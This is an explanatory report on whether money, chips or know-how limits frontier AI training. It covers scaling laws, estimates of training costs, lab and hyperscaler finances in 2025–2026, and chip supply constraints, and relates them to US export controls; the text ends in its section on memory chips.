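# Money, Chips or Know-How: What Limits Frontier AI Training, and What That Means for Chip Export Controls

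## What would it mean for money, chips or know-how to be the bottleneck?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) follow some way behind. All of these companies need capital, large numbers of specialised chips, and people who know how to train a capable model on them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A limit on chips hurts a developer that lacks chips far more than one that lacks money or skill, so it matters for policy which of the three is scarcest.

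### Building a frontier model

Researchers first train many small models to find out which data, network designs and settings work best, then apply the best choices at a larger scale. The next stage is pre-training, a large run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge number of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

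Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says post-training needs a moderate amount of compute (in effect, chip time) and a great deal of labour. The amount of compute has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from its o1 model to the next, o3.

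The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or do work. Every answer takes chip time, so inference uses chips for as long as the model is in service.

The final training run, which produces the released model, may use only a small share of a lab's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Serving paying customers doesn't necessarily use most of a lab's chips either. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that it accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. A lab that runs short of chips can therefore protect its final run for a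 while by cutting experiments, though the damage will show up later.

### Units and scaling laws

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

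Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures chip stocks in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At full rated speed, a thousand H100s would finish the Chinchilla run in about a week, but real runs reach only part of that speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

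Labs spend so heavily on compute because its effect is predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. With model size and data well chosen, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 gives the same percentage cut as going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step takes ten times as many extra chips.

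These "scaling laws" are empirical patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall and warns that the slope differs between experimental settings. Loss is only a stand-in for what a model can do, but broader measures follow a similar pattern. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, rise almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that holds, the capability gap between two labs depends much more on the ratio of their training compute than on the absolute difference.

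Better methods can improve a model without extra compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, predicted that the compute used to train an earlier model, Gopher, would have produced better results in a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla was trained to test this prediction, and it outperformed Gopher.

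### A simple model of the bottleneck

Two lines of algebra are enough to bring the three inputs together:

E = A × C

C = the smaller of M/p and H

E is effective compute, the quantity that drives capability. C is physical compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In their example, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose about 700-fold on that measure. M is the money a lab can spend on compute, p is the price of compute, and H is the number of chips the lab can obtain, however much it is willing to pay.

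An input is a binding constraint if a lab would benefit from more of it but not from more of the other inputs. Suppose there are three labs, and one H100-equivalent costs $20,000 a year. Thrift has good methods but little money. Quota has good methods and plenty of money, but sellers will supply it with only a small number of chips. Novice has plenty of money and can buy plenty of chips, but its methods are a quarter as efficient as the other labs'.

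| | Thrift | Quota | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for compute (M) | $1 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Chips it can afford (M/p) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips it can obtain (H) | 200,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Compute (C) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Efficiency (A) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **Effective compute (E)** | **50,000** | **50,000** | **50,000** |
| Gain from $100 million more for chips | 5,000 | 0 | 1,250 |
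| Gain from 5,000 more chips on offer | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Gain from methods 10% better | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

All three labs would produce models of about the same quality, so an outsider could not tell from the models alone what each lab lacked. But the labs need different remedies. Another $100 million would get Thrift 10% more effective compute but would not help Quota, which already has $3 billion that it cannot turn into chips. The chance to buy 5,000 more chips would help Quota a great deal, but Thrift could not pay for them.

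Know-how does not fit the strict definition. Because A multiplies C, a better method helps every lab, so no lab is short of know-how in the way that Quota is short of chips. Novice stands out because it gains more per dollar from better methods than from chips. Spending $100 million on chips adds 1,250 units of E, while spending it on a research team that lifts A from 0.25 to 0.30 adds 10,000. Fully adopting the methods that Thrift and Quota already use would add 150,000, and Novice would need 600,000 more chips to gain that much from chips alone. Calling know-how the bottleneck therefore means that better methods are the cheapest available way to raise E, usually because somebody else already has them.

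The product A × C is a simplification that fails in at least two known ways. Some methods help more at large scale than at small, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so A partly depends on C. And in reinforcement learning, a bad method may limit performance however many chips a lab has. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training recipes and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. They could predict the later part of a long run from its earlier part, but different recipes levelled off at different heights. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of test problems solved. It is less certain how often labs reach such ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually lies far beyond what most developers can afford, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the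 range they work in. Its forecasts held in mathematics at up to twice the compute used for the fit, but were less reliable in coding.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like a left and a right shoe. In the model above, money and obtainable chips are perfect complements, since whichever is smaller determines C. Methods and compute are substitutes, since a lab with half the chips keeps up if its methods are twice as good.

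Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If researchers and chips are substitutes in this work, a lab short of chips can hire more people and design its tests more carefully. If they are complements, a chip shortage also slows progress on methods, so the lab falls behind in both training compute and methods.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly labs shift from staff to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. Their first version counts raw research compute and gives 2.58, which clearly implies substitutes. Their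 second counts how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and so implies near-perfect complements. The results differ because a unit of compute has become much cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment has become more expensive.

Neither number is strong evidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Worse, the authors had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second version depends on measuring that number. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

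### One lab, a whole industry, and the passage of time

Extra money can get one lab more chips even when it can't get the industry as a whole any more. Suppose the industry has a million chips to share this year and all labs together spend $20 billion, so each chip costs $20,000. If Thrift alone raises another $100 million, it can outbid other labs for close to 5,000 more chips, and the price barely moves. If every lab spends 10% more, the price rises to $22,000 and nobody gets an extra chip. The binding constraint was money for Thrift but chip production for the industry.

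Real labs still have room to grow by taking over computing capacity that now serves other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI documents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) predicts that both will raise their share of the world's compute quickly over the next few years, and argues that further growth on the same path would then take an economic transformation. There are already signs of an industry-wide limit. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it.

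The answer also depends on the time span. Within a year, H hardly changes, because chips come from existing factories and run in existing data centres. Over five years, companies can build more of both, and a lab with a good product can earn the money it lacked. Some gaps in know-how close much sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several other labs produced their own within months.

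H differs between countries because it depends on law and local industry. An American lab and a Chinese lab with the same budget and equally good researchers can therefore end up in the positions of Thrift and Quota. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It is less sure about the longer run.

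A chip export control is a legal rule that bars companies from selling certain chips to buyers in a given country, or requires them to get a government licence first. It lowers H for labs in that country, or raises p where they can still get chips by a more expensive route. It does not directly affect A, because it does not take away methods that their researchers already know or can read about.

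A shortage of chips could still affect A indirectly, by limiting experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how large this effect might be by cataloguing 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, and Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. But the count covers only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later testing at full scale. Labs use most of their research compute for work other than final runs, which suggests that these omissions are large. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of computation, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the typical improvement would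 need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, still a small fraction of the hardware behind a frontier training run in 2025.

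## What does it cost to develop a frontier model, and how fast is the cost rising?

The cost of a frontier model depends on whether it includes the full price of the hardware or only the share used up in training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up about $40 million of hardware and energy, and that the same hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. A company that didn't already own the hardware would have needed the $800 million, or a cloud company willing to rent it the machines.

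### Three ways to count the cost

The $40 million is an amortised cost, meaning the value that hardware loses while a run is using it. Cottier and colleagues start from the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, and assume that this value falls by about 28% a year as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. Their formula comes to this:

Hardware cost of a run = V × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

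V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the servers and network. 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate of loss equivalent to a 28% fall over a year. A three-month run uses up about 8% of the starting value, which is the main reason GPT-4's two figures are so far apart. The researchers then add the cost of electricity. On average, the chips themselves make up 44% of the total, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

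A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by cloud companies' hourly price at the time. The resulting costs are about twice the amortised ones on average. Cottier and colleagues expect these to be overestimates, since frontier developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. Amortised cost, however, leaves out the building that houses the machines, and neither method counts what a developer pays for training data.

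Both methods cover only the final run. To estimate the cost of full development, the researchers added experiments, failed attempts and research staff for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For three of the models, they assumed a typical person on the list of contributors spent a fifth of their time on the project. A full-time researcher or engineer cost a median of $330,000 a year.

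*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the summary of a longer paper, puts hardware at 47–67% of development cost, staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. A later version of the full paper lowers the top of the hardware range to 64%. The staff figures include equity, without which staff made up no more than a third of the cost. The split was fairly stable over time. In the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the amortised hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the percentage spent on staff hardly changed.

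Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices were twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. That makes the growth rate more trustworthy than the cost of any single model, because an error that multiplies every model's cost by the same factor doesn't change the trend.

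The cost estimates for Google's models are especially uncertain because Google does not sell its AI chips, called TPUs, so they have no market price. For the TPU v4, the researchers estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for a comparable chip from another company, then settled on a figure in between, about $5,200. Google's true cost per chip could be less than half or more than twice that. With Google's models excluded, cost roughly tripled each year.

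### A run costed by hand

The rental method needs only three inputs. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that the run achieves 40% of that speed, a percentage called the utilisation.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 347 million chip-hours

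A cluster of 100,000 such chips would take about 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the going rate according to Epoch AI, the bill comes to $694 million. Other plausible values of utilisation and price give quite different answers:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 463 million | $694 million | $926 million | $1,389 million |
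| 40% | 347 million | $521 million | $694 million | $1,042 million |
| 50% | 278 million | $417 million | $556 million | $833 million |

The highest figure in the table is more than three times the lowest, for the same amount of computation. At the middle price, engineers with the know-how to raise utilisation from 40% to 50% save $139 million.

Amortising the hardware gives a lower cost for the same run. Suppose each chip, with its share of servers and networking, cost $40,000 new. The run uses about 39,600 chip-years, and each chip loses about $12,900 in value in a year, so the hardware cost is about $510 million. If the chips were a year old when training began, the cost would fall to about $370 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2023 dollars, including energy.

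Outsiders don't know the inputs this precisely. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion, but the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If their errors are independent, the 80% range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million, or about a factor of two either side of the middle.

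### Has any run cost a billion dollars?

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4's $40 million and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this sooner. In April 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

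Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, more than the roughly $300 million that growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would imply for July 2025. If costs had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, the record training cost would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the record from Epoch AI's data, shows that the highest published estimate was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

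This is weak evidence against the forecast, because outsiders can estimate the cost of fewer and fewer leading models. Epoch AI's list of models with cost estimates includes nothing from OpenAI after GPT-4, nothing from Google after Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and nothing from Anthropic at all. Some developer may well have spent $1 billion on a run that is missing from the list. The estimates also depend on the method used. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, Grok 4 itself would have cost slightly more than $1 billion to train on rented chips.

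Costs have risen more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation than it used to. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4 but cost only about 12 times as much, so the price of a unit of computation roughly halved in a little over two years. Still, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 mostly because developers spent more, and less because hardware improved.

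### From the final run to the research budget

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best public measure of how much the cost of a final training run understates the cost of developing a model. Press reports put its compute costs that year at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, plus $1 billion for research, which OpenAI spreads over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spreads research costs over two years, and so incurred $2 billion of them in 2024. It added the $3 billion for training to get about $5 billion of research compute, including training.

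The estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models is fairly robust. Even if all three inputs to the GPT-4.5 estimate were at the top of their ranges, that model would account for less than a quarter of the total. If OpenAI spreads its research costs over three years instead of two, the total rises to $6 billion and the final runs' share shrinks. The underlying figures are less solid because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of that year.

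OpenAI therefore spent about ten times as much on research compute as on its final runs, far above the multiple of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. They based their multiple on GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM, and Meta's computing infrastructure in general, all of which predate the recent growth in experiments and reinforcement learning. Their multiple was also meant to cover only the compute used to develop one particular model, while OpenAI's budget also paid for projects that never led to a release and for early work on later models.

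The smaller multiple better estimates what a follower would spend to copy a known type of model, since the follower can skip many of the dead ends. The whole budget is more relevant for a company trying to stay at the frontier. The same distinction applies to DeepSeek's famously low cost figure, which covers only the final training run.

### What three developers spent in 2025

Company accounts avoid the need to guess at clusters and chip prices. Epoch AI compiled them for three developers, in millions of dollars, with each item's share of total expenses in brackets:

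| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–June 2025 |
| Basis | Press reports | Company's listing documents | Company's listing documents |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including "other" | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
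| Other | Included in staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed figures before going public in January 2026. Epoch AI worked out the Anthropic column from reports in *The Information*, a technology news site, and calls it somewhat speculative. For example, it estimated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, and it could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

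Anthropic's later filings support the estimate. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that uses those filings, reports revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and spending of $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. For Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion to be right, Anthropic must have spent about $2.4 billion on compute in the last quarter. That is plausible because it falls between the average of $1.5 billion a quarter earlier in the year and the $3.4 billion implied for the first quarter of 2026.

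Research compute was a large expense for all three companies, and for the two Chinese ones it was several times revenue. Over a full year, MiniMax's spending on it comes to about $190 million and Z.ai's to about $370 million. Anthropic spent roughly 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. The Chinese figures are scaled up from part of the year, so they are probably too low if spending rose during the year. The accounts cannot show whether the two companies spent so little because they lacked money or because they could not get more chips.

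They do allow a rough check on how developers divide spending between staff and compute. For each dollar of research compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Estimates by Cottier and colleagues for the four older models imply 41 to 96 cents per dollar of hardware and energy. The difference may come from accounting rather than a shift in spending from staff to chips. Cottier and colleagues used amortised costs, and rental prices are about twice as high. Doubling their compute costs gives a range of 20 to 48 cents, which includes both Chinese companies' figures.

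### Spending in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. In the whole of 2023, it spent $433 million. The quarterly figure comes from Anthropic's own accounts, which have not yet been audited. Compute made up more than half of the company's operating expenses that quarter, which totaled $17.5 billion according to the same filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

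Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The OpenAI figures are less certain because the company has not published comparable accounts. By the estimates above, OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* forecast that it would spend more than $15 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is a plan, so actual spending may differ.

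Both companies' budgets have therefore grown faster than the cost of a final training run, which has historically risen 2.4 times a year. Some of the extra money pays for serving customers, but research spending has also grown quickly. Downing puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves about $6 billion for research, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. A final run costing $1 billion would have used only about a sixth of that $6 billion.

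Spending can also grow faster than the amount of compute it buys. Anthropic said that $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It did not say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion under multi-year contracts instead of $9.9 billion, and higher prices would explain part of the rise in spending since the spring.

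Data centre owners also have to pay for the sites before developers can rent them. A typical AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. These figures are for a hypothetical US site filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers and owned by one of the largest cloud companies.

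Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment, and allowing for the return investors expect, brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. This depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity matters much less. At the model's assumed power use and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $0.6 billion a year, or about 7% of the total.

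Another estimate by Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, about 16% above the $38 billion. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and everything else for $14 billion. Published figures nearer $30 billion usually refer to a gigawatt of power for the whole site, which supports fewer servers because cooling and other equipment use part of it. A developer that rents avoids the up-front payment, but its rent has to cover the owner's annual costs and profit, and the owner may want a commitment of many years before building.

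## Do the richest American labs run short of money or of chips first?

Chips were scarcer than money for Anthropic in late 2026. It had access to well over $100 billion, yet was paying extra for chips it could get at short notice. OpenAI also had access to well over $100 billion, but its sales had stopped growing and investors had become harder to persuade, so it was less clear whether money or chips were scarcer there.

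### How Anthropic borrowed for its chips and data centres

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was then under $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion for the programme, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centres to house them.

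Investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, lend the $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal, not to Anthropic itself. That company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loan, and the lenders have a claim on the racks if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the hardware that secures it. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

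Most of the lenders also wanted protection from a company with a longer record than Anthropic's. Broadcom, a chip company that earns more when customers install more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The loan has three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
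| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The difference between 5.75% and 8.5% is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the higher rate also compensates the B lenders for being repaid after the others. On $24 billion, the extra 2.75 points would cost $660 million a year. Anthropic could have afforded that, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. It is less certain that lenders would have supplied the whole sum without Broadcom, because they lent only 13% of it relying on just Anthropic's payments and the racks.

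The data centres follow the same pattern. At each site, a separate company borrows to construct the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the site with the most detailed public record, lenders still charged 7.75% interest on $3.2 billion. Epoch AI suggests the lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

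Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The timing of the debt supports this, since lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, counting on growth they had not yet seen. Anthropic's annualised revenue jumped to more than $47 billion only in May.

But this is a single case, and the borrower turned out to be one of the fastest-growing companies in history. The method may also be hard to repeat on a much larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of hardware by the end of 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt and the same share of backing, that would take up to $690 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees.

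Anthropic also has plenty of its own money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share-sale prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion available by the end of September, including an unused credit line. That would cover more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. The November share sale brought in another $81 billion.

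### How money could become the limit

Labs rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres, so they also depend on the hyperscalers' finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, had grown about 23% a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

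The forecast was about right. Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011. Two of the companies reached that point sooner than their own trends implied, judging by the quarterly figures in Wang's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the companies' results.

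| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend turned negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Some of this was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter, for example, but its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine.

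A company can have negative free cash flow without running out of money. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis, and they have other ways to pay. They cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026).

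Further growth now depends on outside investors, who are showing signs of doubt. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results. Alphabet's fell more than 12% in a day, its largest drop ever, although weak advertising sales and lower profits also contributed.

If capital spending and cash flow both keep to their trends, the five companies will spend about $370 billion more in 2027 than they bring in, and investors would have to supply the difference. Analysts' forecasts from July were less extreme, with annual capital spending rising by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and cash flow rising by about $340 billion (The Next Web, 2026, citing Reuters). The gap could also shrink if the new data centres pay off quickly. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter, and Microsoft's and Amazon's grew by 48% and 39%.

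The labs have also taken on large obligations. Anthropic's November 2026 filing disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as stretching over the next two decades. The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. It excludes another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so a company with plenty of cash could run short if demand fell.

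Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is much weaker evidence of money trouble. It included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company blamed the loss mainly on the high price of short-term compute, so the loss is at least as strong evidence of a chip shortage as of a money shortage.

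The doubts about OpenAI are more serious. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds that the round's original target was $30 billion, that OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, and that it expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027.

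Even so, a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last about three years at the rate planned for 2027. So OpenAI can pay for the chips it has on order for the next year or two. Slow sales and reluctant investors threaten its ability to place bigger orders after that. Most of these figures come from anonymous sources, since OpenAI is private and does not publish full accounts.

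Some of the people who call money the real bottleneck stand to gain from saying so. The Information ran *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* as partner content, separate from its own reporting. The article quotes executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which need outside capital to buy the chips they rent out. These companies benefit if lenders come to see their business as safe.

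Their remarks do not fully support the title either. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave says that capital markets will always have money for projects with creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda says the difficulty can be "more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build while demand appears much faster.

Claims that chips are the limit deserve the same caution. Memory makers can charge more if buyers fear a shortage, and a lab selling shares would like investors to think that only a lack of chips limits its sales. Broadcom and Google also profit from the TPU orders that their guarantees make possible.

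### What holds back the supply of chips

A working AI chip needs several things that only a few companies can supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory closely enough for them to exchange data at high speed. The finished chips then need a data centre with enough electricity.

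Memory appears to be the tightest of these in late 2026. The contract price of a common ordinary memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, as Herbst reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). AI servers use a lot of ordinary memory, and the three big makers have moved factory capacity to HBM, leaving less for other kinds of memory. HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

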